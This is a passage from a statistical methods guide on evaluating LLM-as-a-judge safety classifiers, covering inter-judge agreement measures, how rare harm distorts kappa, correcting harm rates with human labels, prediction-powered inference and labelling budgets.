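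The panel's lead over the best judge may be smaller than three points, because the reference labels favour the panel. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the data generator's label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it. Their audit suggests that about 2% of all labels are wrong but were accepted this way, and each one counts as a success for the panel. Counting them as errors instead lowers the panel's score to about 93%. If the best judge was right on half of these items, its score would stay at about 92%.

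Panels can also reveal an outlier. In one category of harm, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Claude Haiku's safety labels matched those of the other judges only 45% of the time, because it often labelled responses unsafe that the others labelled safe. This doesn't establish that Haiku was wrong, but a researcher using only Haiku would have had no reason to check its labels.

Disagreement among judges is also a good guide to which items people should read. In the product study, the majority was right 98.8% of the time when more than 85% of judges agreed, but 65.1% when fewer than half did. A human audit of 100 unanimous labels overturned none, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Kohli's judges did worse when unanimous, probably because the test included many items on which people disagreed. Even there, having people check every MNLI item without a unanimous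 verdict would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but they would have had to read 68% of the items and would have missed the 29 errors on which all nine judges agreed.

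## What agreement among a few judges can and cannot show

A study that compares judges samples both responses and judges. It often includes thousands of responses but may include only two or three judge models. A confidence interval calculated from the responses alone can make the results look more general than they are.

### Thousands of responses, three judges

Testing two judges on more responses gives a more precise estimate of how often they agree, but shows nothing about a third judge. If two judges agree on 90% of 100 responses, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 10,000 responses and the same rate of agreement, it falls to 0.6. Kadadekar's kappa of 0.69 between Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B has a narrow confidence interval because it is based on thousands of responses, but it describes only that pair.

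*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 models with access to software tools would carry out unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. OpenAI's o4-mini labelled each response as complying, objecting but complying anyway, using the tool to report or resist the request, or ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro relabelled 607 of the responses. Agreement among the three judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for two or more judges), was 0.781 (95% interval 0.726 to 0.833).

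The researchers calculated that interval by resampling the 607 responses 1,000 times with the same three judges. The pairwise kappas were 0.830 for o4-mini and Opus, 0.778 for Opus and Gemini, and 0.736 for o4-mini and Gemini. Dropping one judge would leave one of these three values, and their range is almost as wide as the interval. A fourth judge's agreement with the others could fall outside both ranges.

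Each judge belongs to two of the three pairs, so the kappas aren't independent measurements. Both of the lower kappas involve Gemini, so a single unusual judge could account for both.

Even the interval for responses may be too narrow. The benchmark has only 108 scenarios, so many of the 607 responses must answer versions of the same request. If a scenario is hard to judge, the judges may disagree on several responses to it for the same reason.

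### How many judges a trend needs

Suppose a researcher tests judges with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters and finds, as predicted, that accuracy rises with size. If size had nothing to do with accuracy, all six possible orders of the three judges would be equally likely, so the predicted order would appear by chance one time in six. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong when there is no real trend, therefore can't fall below about 0.17, however many responses the judges label.

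| Judges | Pairs of judges | Smallest one-sided p-value for a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/24 = 0.042 |
| 5 | 10 | 1/120 = 0.008 |

With four judges, the result is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if the order is perfect and the researcher predicted its direction in advance. Without a prediction, the p-value doubles to 0.083. If two neighbouring judges swap places, it rises to 4/24, or 0.17, even with a prediction. With five judges and a prediction, the p-value after one such swap is 5/120, or 0.042.

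A large set of responses can still show that the 70-billion-parameter judge is more accurate than the 8-billion one on that kind of material, but not that size is the reason, because the two judges probably also differ in training data and release date.

Testing whether judges from the same family agree more than judges from different families takes even more judges. Three judges from three families form three cross-family pairs and no within-family pairs. Four judges, two from each of two families, form two within-family pairs and four cross-family pairs. Four judges can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so if family made no difference, pairing them by family would still give the highest average agreement a third of the time. Eight judges, two from each of four families, can be split into pairs in 105 ways, which is enough for a convincing test. Even Kohli's nine judges, which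 were equivalent to about two independent votes, formed only two within-family pairs out of 36.

### A panel with two Llama members

The panel in *Latent Safety Probes*, two Llama judges and one Qwen judge, ran locally and labelled 200 responses in each scenario. If related training made judges agree, the two Llama judges should have had the highest kappa of the three pairs.

| Scenario | Llama Guard and Llama 70B | Llama Guard and Qwen | Llama 70B and Qwen |
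|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.743 | 0.851 | 0.911 |
| Changed persona | 0.660 | 0.828 | 0.660 |
| Mixed languages | 0.826 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Sycophancy | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.798 |

The Llama pair never had the highest kappa, and in three of the four scenarios it had the lowest or tied for it. Sharing a family therefore didn't inflate the panel's average agreement here. Family could still have an effect, because one Llama judge is a guard model and the other is a general model, and that difference could hide any similarity from shared training.

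Adding a Qwen guard model would help separate these explanations. The panel would then have a guard model and a general model from each family, so the researcher could compare pairs that share a family with pairs that share a type. Four judges would still be too few for a general claim about families.

In a fifth scenario, all three kappas were exactly 1. *Latent Safety Probes* calls this result degenerate and does not treat it as evidence of independent agreement. When judges give every response the same label, kappa becomes 0/0, and some software may report that as perfect agreement.

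### Why agreement cannot reveal accuracy

When two judges give a response opposite labels, one of them must be wrong, so twelve disagreements mean at least twelve errors between them. Agreement does not limit the number of errors, because both judges can be wrong about the same response.

Assuming that errors are independent helps, but two judges' labels still don't provide enough information to estimate how accurate each judge is. The labels fall into four groups: both judges flag the response, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The four shares must add up to 100%, so any three determine the fourth. That leaves three numbers for estimating five unknowns: the true share of harmful responses, and each judge's recall and specificity.

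Suppose that, out of 1,000 responses, both judges flag 170, each flags another 90 alone, and neither flags the remaining 650. Their kappa is 0.53. Even if the judges are equally accurate and make independent errors, very different situations would produce exactly these labels:

| True harm rate | Recall of each judge | Specificity of each judge |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 100% | 87.8% |
| 20.0% | 90% | 90% |
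| 39.8% | 65.4% | 100% |

The judges might miss none of the harm or more than a third of it. Collecting a million responses would make the 170, 90, 90 and 650 more precise, but it would not show which row is correct.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way around this for medical tests. Applying two tests to two populations with different rates of disease gives six free proportions from which to estimate six unknowns. Their method assumes that the tests' errors are independent. It also requires each test to have the same recall and specificity in both populations, as *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains. A researcher could try the method with judges by using ordinary and adversarial requests as the two populations. That would probably break the second assumption, since a judge that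 works well on ordinary responses may raise many more false alarms on adversarial ones.

With three judges, one set of responses can be enough to estimate the judges' error rates without reference labels. There are eight possible patterns of labels and so seven free proportions. There are also seven unknowns, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out: the prevalence and each judge's recall and specificity. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces this method to Dawid and Skene's work in 1979.

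The calculation starts with how often two judges flag the same response beyond what their separate flag rates would produce. If their errors are independent, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives this excess as

excess for A and B = p(1 − p) × (recall of A + specificity of A − 1) × (recall of B + specificity of B − 1)

where p is the prevalence. Three judges give three such equations. Multiplying the excess for A and B by the excess for A and C, then dividing by the excess for B and C, removes everything about B and C. What remains is p(1 − p) times the square of A's term. A further equation, based on how often all three judges flag the same response, separates p from the judges' accuracy.

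The answer depends on the judges' errors being independent. In the earlier example of two identical judges, both flagged the same 240 of 1,000 responses, with 80% recall and 90% specificity. If a third judge gives identical labels, the calculation gives a harmful rate of 24%, instead of the true 20%, and perfect accuracy for all three judges.

Partly shared errors can mislead the researcher in another way. Suppose three judges each have 90% recall and 90% specificity, and 20% of responses are harmful. Judges A and B have an error correlation of 0.4 within both the harmful and the harmless responses, while judge C's errors are independent of theirs. The calculation gives:

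| | Estimated recall | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Judges A and B | 94% | 94% |
| Judge C | 77% | 89% |

It also gives a harm rate of 23%. The three judges are equally accurate, but C looks much worse because it doesn't share the others' mistakes. A researcher who trusted these figures might drop C, the judge that adds the most information. Torrance (1994) studied this problem with medical tests in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*.

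The labels from three judges can't show how large the dependence among the judges is, because estimating the seven unknowns already takes all seven proportions. In one example from *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, assuming independence gives an estimate of 0.502 when the true value is 0.525. Allowing for the dependence widens the estimate to a range of 0.413 to 0.597. The paper recommends using human labels or other outside evidence to decide how much dependence to allow for, or fixing a range in advance.

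Four judges give 15 free proportions for estimating nine unknowns, so four is the smallest panel size that allows a test of independence on a single set of responses. If the model of independent errors fits the 15 proportions badly, the researcher has reason to reject it. Correcting the model is harder because, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out, the researcher has to know which tests depend on one another. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* argues that shared training data and methods can make language models' errors depend on each other in any way at all, in which case the labels can only narrow the harm rate to a range.

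No number of judges can reveal a fault that they all share, such as flagging every refusal that names a danger as harmful. The judges could still pass a test of independence and appear highly accurate, because they would be consistently detecting something other than harm.

*Lumen-bench* shows how much human labels can change a result that the judges agree on. When the four labels were reduced to harmful or harmless, pairs of the three judges agreed on 95% to 98% of responses. One of the researchers, a native Portuguese speaker, also labelled 83 Portuguese responses without knowing which model had produced them. Using those labels to correct the result for all 16,822 responses with substantive tool calls lowered the harmful share from 94.8% to 82.5%, with an interval of 69% to 93%. Most of that correction comes from three responses that o4-mini had labelled as compliance and the researcher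 had not counted as harmful. The size of the correction is therefore very uncertain, but the agreement among the judges did not indicate that any correction might be needed.

### When harm is rare

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether rewording or translating a harmful request changes a model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response, and GPT-4o relabelled 250 of them as a check. Those 250 were spread evenly across five models and five versions of the requests.

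The judges gave the same label to 95.2% of the responses, but their kappa was only 0.67. One judge labelled 21 responses unsafe and the other 19, which is enough to work out the full table:

| | Second judge: unsafe | Second judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: unsafe | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| First judge: safe | 5 | 224 | 229 |
| Total | 19 | 231 | 250 |

With so few unsafe labels, chance agreement is 0.853, so kappa is (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.67. If each judge had labelled half the responses unsafe, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 95.2% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

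Most of the agreement comes from 224 responses that both judges passed. Of the 26 responses that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 14. Because there are so few flags, the kappa is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.85.

It's tempting to treat the lower kappa as a mathematical quirk, but it reflects a real problem. Suppose two judges each have 90% recall and 95% specificity, with independent errors:

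| True harm rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.56 | 67% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.41 | 49% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.13 | 15% |

The judges are equally good in every row. As harm becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of their flags, so they agree less about which responses are harmful. This decline shows up in kappa but not in raw agreement. However, when sets have different harm rates, a researcher can't conclude from their kappas that one pair of judges is better.

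Zhou and colleagues also had a person label 185 responses, and Claude's kappa with that person was 0.86. They had deliberately included a larger share of unsafe responses in this sample, which tends to raise kappa, so the result doesn't mean Claude agreed better with the person than with GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the similar totals, 21 and 19, that their overall rates don't depend on one judge's calibration. That is reasonable, since the disagreements nearly cancel out. The totals are weaker support for their main finding, that 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one under at least one of four other versions. False alarms add up across the four versions. If Claude wrongly flagged 2% of harmless responses at random, there would be at least one false alarm for 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, of requests. Repeating the original request five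 times never changed its safety label in the two models they tested, so purely random errors seem unlikely. Errors that depend on the wording of the response remain possible, as they acknowledge.

A few labels can decide the result when harm is very rare. In the sycophancy scenario in *Latent Safety Probes*, the panel's majority labelled only two of 200 responses unsafe, and the judges disagreed on six. The average kappa was 0.436, which failed the paper's threshold of 0.6. The reported figures fit these counts:

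| Judges that flagged the response | Responses |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Qwen and Llama 70B | 1 |
| Qwen only | 1 |
| Llama Guard only | 4 |
| None | 193 |

The three judges were unanimous on 97% of the responses. If Llama Guard had flagged the response that both other judges flagged, and had not flagged one of the four that it flagged alone, the average kappa would have been 0.62, so changing two of the 600 labels would have turned the result from a fail into a pass.

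### Choosing a coefficient

Several statistics adjust agreement for chance, but they define chance differently. Cohen's kappa uses each judge's own flag rate. Fleiss' kappa uses the average rate across judges. Krippendorff's alpha also pools the judges' labels, adds a small correction for sample size and can handle missing labels. Gwet's AC1 assumes much less chance agreement when one label dominates. For two labels and an average flag rate of q, the formulas for chance agreement are

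Fleiss' kappa: q² + (1 − q)²

Gwet's AC1: 2q(1 − q)

In the sample of 250, q is 8%, so chance agreement is 0.853 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.147 for AC1. The same labels then give very different scores:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.67 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 |

Some researchers prefer AC1 for this reason. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, reported it instead of Cohen's kappa when their two annotators gave most items the same label. The annotators agreed on 92% of one set of 200 answer pairs, with an AC1 of 0.918. A low kappa could have been misleading for annotators who had good reason to give nearly everything the same label.

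AC1 has a serious weakness for finding rare harm. Two judges who ignore the responses and each flag a random 5% will agree 90.5% of the time, because both pass almost everything. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is about 0.90. A high AC1 therefore doesn't show that the judges can recognise harm. The table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can use it to calculate any of these measures and see how many responses both judges flagged.

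Verbal labels for agreement can also mislead, because they depend on the share of harmful responses as well as on the judges. Zhou and colleagues write that their two judges "substantially agree". A widely used scale calls kappas between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" and those up to 0.20 "slight". By that scale, the imaginary judges with 90% recall and 95% specificity have substantial agreement when half the responses are harmful and slight agreement when 1% are.

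### Six judges in six languages

Vishnubhotla and colleagues give the broadest example of how agreement depends on the question. Six judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B) answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses, 300 to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as whether someone should get a loan, and 56 to requests about violence, crime and similar dangers. Google Translate then put the requests and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

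The table gives raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha for the English versions.

| Question | Regulated advice | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74%, alpha −0.04 | 92%, alpha 0.60 |
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8%, alpha 0.40 | 95%, alpha 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 90%, alpha 0.19 | 90%, alpha 0.78 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 82%, alpha 0.13 | 81%, alpha 0.52 |
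| Does it explain its answer? | 77%, alpha 0.54 | 77%, alpha 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85%, alpha 0.19 | 54%, alpha 0.03 |

The judges agreed on helpfulness 90% of the time in both groups, but alpha was four times higher for violence and crime than for regulated advice. Almost every response to regulated advice requests was helpful, so the judges could agree without telling helpful answers from unhelpful ones. Refusals of regulated advice were so rare that even 99.8% agreement gave an alpha of only 0.40.

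Agreement on safety followed much the same pattern in every language. Alpha stayed between −0.04 and −0.01 for regulated advice, and ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French for violence and crime. The French and Farsi figures for regulated advice are identical for all six questions, probably because of a copying error. Translating the requests adds no new judges, and the 300 requests for regulated advice are variations on only 50 originals.

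Claude Haiku, the outlier mentioned earlier, caused most of the disagreement about the safety of regulated advice. Pairs of judges agreed about 77% of the time, averaged over the languages. Without Haiku, agreement among the other five was about 93%. A study that happened to leave Haiku out would have reported much higher agreement on the same responses.

Haiku may have followed the instructions best of all the judges. It labelled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The judge prompt lists advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance could have negative consequences, as an example of unsafe content. In one case, GPT-4o mini predicted a named woman's credit score and gave no explanation or warning. Gemini labelled the English version safe and the Hindi version unsafe, and a human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. The study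 has no human labels for the full set, so it is unclear whether Haiku was right overall. Still, a majority vote would have overruled Haiku on most of these responses, and choosing judges for high agreement would have removed it from the panel.

### What a study can claim

The wording of a claim should match the number of judges behind it. The first two examples below use results from the studies above, and the last two use invented results.

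| Judges | A claim the evidence supports | A claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Two | "Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o gave the same label to 238 of 250 responses. Both labelled 14 unsafe, and they disagreed on 12." | "Language models agree about which responses are harmful." |
| Three | "On 607 responses, the kappas between o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 0.74 to 0.83." | "Judges from different families agree as often as judges from the same family." |
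| Five | "As predicted, accuracy rose with size across all five judges (one-sided p = 0.008)." | "Making a judge larger makes it more accurate." |
| Many | "Across 30 judges from ten families, the average kappa was 0.60 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.69, from resampling families and responses). The estimate applies to similar judges and responses." | "The judges agree, so their labels are correct." |

In the last example, the researcher resamples whole families because judges from one developer may resemble each other. Even 30 judges support a claim only about agreement. A claim about accuracy requires human labels but only one judge, as in "The judge flagged 45 of the 50 responses that people had labelled harmful."

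## How to check a local judge and correct its counts

A few hundred human labels are often enough to measure a local judge's accuracy, and the researcher can also use them to correct the judge's count of harmful responses.

### Fix the judge before drawing the sample

The researcher first writes down the definition of harm, then uses a few dozen practice responses to settle the prompt, software settings and threshold. The final check should use different responses, because a prompt adjusted until it gets 50 responses right will do better on those 50 than on new ones. If the researcher changes the prompt after the check, people have to label a new sample.

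The sample has to include every model and condition in the comparison, since a judge's errors can differ between them. It should also include responses the judge left unlabelled. At least two people then label each response without seeing the judge's label or the model's name, and settle disagreements afterwards. They should work from the definition of harm, not the judge's prompt, because a badly worded prompt could mislead them as well as the judge.

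### How many responses people have to read

The precision of a recall estimate depends on how many harmful responses the sample contains:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / harmful responses)

Estimating a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 138 harmful responses. If 10% of responses are harmful, people have to read about 1,380 random responses for each model to find that many. The 1,242 harmless responses among them are enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 1.7 points. Accepting a margin of about 8 points on recall would cut the reading to roughly 500 responses per model.

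The researcher can get more from the same amount of reading by choosing responses that are likely to reveal mistakes. Suppose the local judge flags 1,800 of 10,000 responses, and a second judge flags another 400 that the local judge passed. People read 710 responses:

| Group | Responses | Read by people | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local judge flagged | 1,800 | 120 | 60 | 15 | 900 |
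| Only the second judge flagged | 400 | 200 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Both judges passed | 7,800 | 390 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Each group's weight is its size divided by the number of responses the researcher read from it. With these weights, the local judge caught an estimated 900 of 1,000 harmful responses, so its estimated recall is 90%. Without them, recall would appear to be 60 / 101, or 59%, because the researcher deliberately over-represented harmful responses that the judge had missed. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting when some comparisons were more likely than others to get a human label.

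The margin of error on recall is now about 4 points, compared with 7 for 710 randomly chosen responses. But much of the estimate depends on the single harmful response in the last row. Finding two more there would lower recall to 87%.

Reading extra flagged responses does not have the same benefit, because it reveals false alarms but not missed harm, which is found only among the responses that the judge passed. If people read 300 flagged and 410 passed responses without a second judge, the margin on recall is about 8 points, slightly worse than for a random sample.

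A researcher with one judge can instead sample items for human labelling more heavily where the judge's probabilities are close to the threshold. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) lists this among several ways to choose items. It also warns that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, so the interval isn't valid if the researcher keeps labelling until the result looks convincing.

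### From the observed rate to the corrected rate

The researcher can correct the observed rate by rearranging the earlier formula for the rate a judge reports. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term and dividing by the bracket gives the corrected rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

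If a judge with 90% recall and 90% specificity flags 20% of responses, the corrected rate of harmful responses is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. More than a third of the flagged responses were false alarms. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and give the uncertainty. If p is the observed rate over n responses, c is the corrected rate, R is recall, S is specificity, and people have read a random sample of m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses, then

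variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − c)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ + c² × R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R + S − 1)²

Suppose the judge labelled 10,000 responses, and people read 400 others drawn the same way, 50 of which were harmful. If the judge's recall and specificity were known exactly, the corrected rate would have a margin of 1 point. Because they are estimates, the margin grows to 3.8 points, and the interval runs from 8.7% to 16.3%. The raw rate of 20%, with a margin of 0.8 points, would look much more precise, but its interval would exclude the true rate.

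Over 80% of the variance in this example comes from the specificity estimate. When harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to many harmless responses. A researcher who only wants to correct the harm rate may therefore need fewer harmful responses than one who wants to publish a precise recall estimate.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by recall + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. A judge that guesses has a J of 0. With 60% recall and 50% specificity, J is 0.1, so a 1-point error in the observed rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate.

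The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. If the judge flags 8% of responses and its measured specificity is 90%, the corrected rate is −2.5%. A judge with that specificity should flag about 10% of responses even if all of them are harmless, so either chance lowered the count or the judge's specificity on these responses is higher than 90%. The researcher can report the estimate as zero, but should still check whether the human-labeled sample is similar to the responses in the study.

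The most dangerous mistake is to measure a judge's errors on one model's answers and use them to correct its counts for another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. The benchmark's answer key showed that Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
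|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using one pair of error rates to correct the counts for both Qwen and Gemma made a wrong answer much worse. One pair couldn't describe Mistral's errors on both, because its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use.

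Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with intervals. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction showed a significant gap between two models that were almost exactly tied.

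A judge can behave differently on different kinds of responses, even when they all come from one model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that uses separate error rates for different groups of outputs. A simple version is to correct the rates for roleplay and plain requests separately, then average them, weighted by the number of responses in each group. Each group needs its own human labels.

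### Is the judge good enough for the claim?

The recall and specificity a judge needs depend on the claim the researcher wants to make. One way to decide whether a judge is accurate enough is to correct its counts using unfavourable but plausible error rates and see whether the conclusion changes.

Suppose the judge flags 30% of model A's responses and 20% of model B's. Its recall is 90% on both, and the human check puts its specificity on each between 85% and 95%. The claim that A is more dangerous is weakest if specificity is 85% on A and 95% on B. The corrected rates are then 20.0% for A and 17.6% for B, so A is still higher. If the judge had flagged only 25% of A's responses, the corrected rates would be 13.3% and 17.6%, and B would be higher. This judge can therefore rank the two models when their flag rates are 30% and 20%, but not when they are 25% and 20%. With the smaller gap, the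 researcher needs more human labels, a better judge or a weaker claim.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects the rate without estimating recall or specificity. It uses the difference between the people's rate and the judge's rate on the responses that both labelled:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate on the checked sample)

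Suppose the judge flags 20% of the large set. On the checked sample, it flags 20.5%, while people find 13% harmful. The judge's rate is 7.5 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 7.5 points from 20% gives a corrected rate of 12.5% for the large set.

A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the people's rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

corrected rate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the checked sample)

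Setting λ = 1 gives the method above, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. The researcher chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate, so a more accurate judge has more influence. In this example the best λ is about 0.53, and the corrected rate is 12.7%.

The table compares the methods for the earlier study, in which the true rate is 12.5%, the judge labels 10,000 responses, and people read 400 others.

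| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 3.8 points |
| People's 400 labels alone | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 2.5 points |

The correction formula can be less precise than counting the human labels alone. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge with 90% recall and specificity makes the formula more precise than human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited judge labels. If recall and specificity are both below about 85%, the formula is never more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples.

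The formula is still useful when the human labels come from a set with a different share of harmful responses. Suppose half the responses in an old checked set were harmful. A judge with 90% recall and specificity would also flag half of them, so its count would match the human count. Prediction-powered inference would then leave the new study's 20% unchanged, while the formula would correct it to 12.5%. Lee and colleagues show that the formula works if recall and specificity are the same in both sets, but that assumption failed in Fiedler's biology test. Labelling a random sample from the study itself and using PPI++ is usually safer. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ at least got the direction right, although its estimate of +14.9 points was three times the true difference.

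### How many human labels a judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much human labeling these methods can save. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, any unbiased method still needs at least half as many randomly sampled human labels as human labeling alone would need for the same precision.

In a safety study, the evaluated model's "accuracy" is the share of its responses that are harmless. The limit of two therefore applies whenever the judge makes errors at least as often as the model gives harmful responses. If only 4% of responses are harmful, for example, even a judge that is right 95% of the time can't replace more than half the human labels.

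The proof first shows that PPI++ is the best unbiased method for yes-or-no labels. With unlimited judge labels, it multiplies the value of each human label by

1 / (1 − correlation²)

where the correlation is between the judge's labels and the people's. The second step shows that the squared correlation can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model. The table applies the formula to two imaginary judges.

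| True harm rate | 90% recall, 90% specificity | 95% recall, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.9 |

At a harm rate of 1%, 400 human labels combined with the weaker judge's labels are worth only about as much as 430 human labels alone. The stronger judge saves a lot of work until harm becomes about as rare as its mistakes.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the savings on a test of general knowledge and a chatbot benchmark. With yes-or-no labels, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when flagship models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its labels, which is possible with a local judge, helped a little. The limit assumes random sampling, so choosing suspicious responses may increase the savings. In their tests, though, dividing the items into groups rarely raised the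 savings above a factor of two at the frontier.

### Can the judge replace a person?

The calculations so far treat people's settled labels as correct. When people often disagree, the researcher can instead check whether the judge does as well as another annotator would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a statistical test for this. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside one person's labels and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees more with the others, counting a tie as a win for both.

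The judge beats a human annotator if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats this test for each person, adjusts for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the people.

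When harm is rare, the basic version can pass a judge that never finds any. Suppose three experts all label the same five of 100 responses harmful. A judge that labels everything harmless matches the remaining experts on 95 responses, and the expert set aside matches them on all 100. The gap of 0.05 is well within the allowance of 0.2, so the judge passes. Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in scores for summaries. People gave 89% of the summaries the top mark for consistency, and a small Mistral model passed on that criterion largely because its marks were similarly skewed. They propose giving rare labels more weight, which a harm study should do.

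*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks how far agreement falls, by default allowing disagreement to rise by at most 10%. It usually measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, so the judge in the example above that passes everything would fail. About 100 items are often enough, although yes-or-no labels need more. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

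Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompting method, while the best open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B, passed on 8 of 17. But Gemma did better on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Human agreement was 0.20, and substituting Gemma's labels raised it to 0.22, while substituting Gemini's lowered it to 0.14. This is a good reason to test a local judge on the study's own material before paying for a stronger model. Passing shows that the judge can stand in for one more annotator from the same group, but it can still share that group's mistakes.

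### Three budgets for one study

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 responses from each of two models. The costs below use the token prices given earlier and assume that each person takes one minute per response and earns $30 an hour. Having two people read a response then costs $1.

| | Local judge, people read 400 responses per model | Local judge, paid flagship relabels 2,000 | Three paid judges label everything |
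|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate cost | $800 | $13 | $300 |
| One judge's unusual leniency or strictness | Detects and measures it | Suggests it | Suggests it, and may outvote it |
| Errors that differ between the two models | Measures them | Detects them only if the judges differ | Detects them only if the judges differ |
| Errors that all the judges share | Detects them | Misses them | Misses them |
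| A badly worded judge prompt | Detects it if people use the definition | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| Corrected harm rate | Yes | No | No |

The panel consists of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. It would probably produce better labels than a weak local judge, but without human labels the researcher couldn't say how much better.

The human check costs the most, but it is the only one of the three that can correct the rates. With a judge like the one in the earlier example, 400 labels per model would be enough to estimate each rate to within about 2.5 points and the difference between the models to within about 3.5. For the $300 that the panel costs, two people could read 150 responses per model and estimate each rate to within about 4 points. That is probably a better use of the money than the panel, unless the local judge is very poor.

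The second judge is most useful for choosing which responses people should read. Claude Haiku 5.5 could relabel all 20,000 responses for about $1.50, and the researcher could then oversample those the judges disagree on, as described above. People still have to read some responses that both judges passed.
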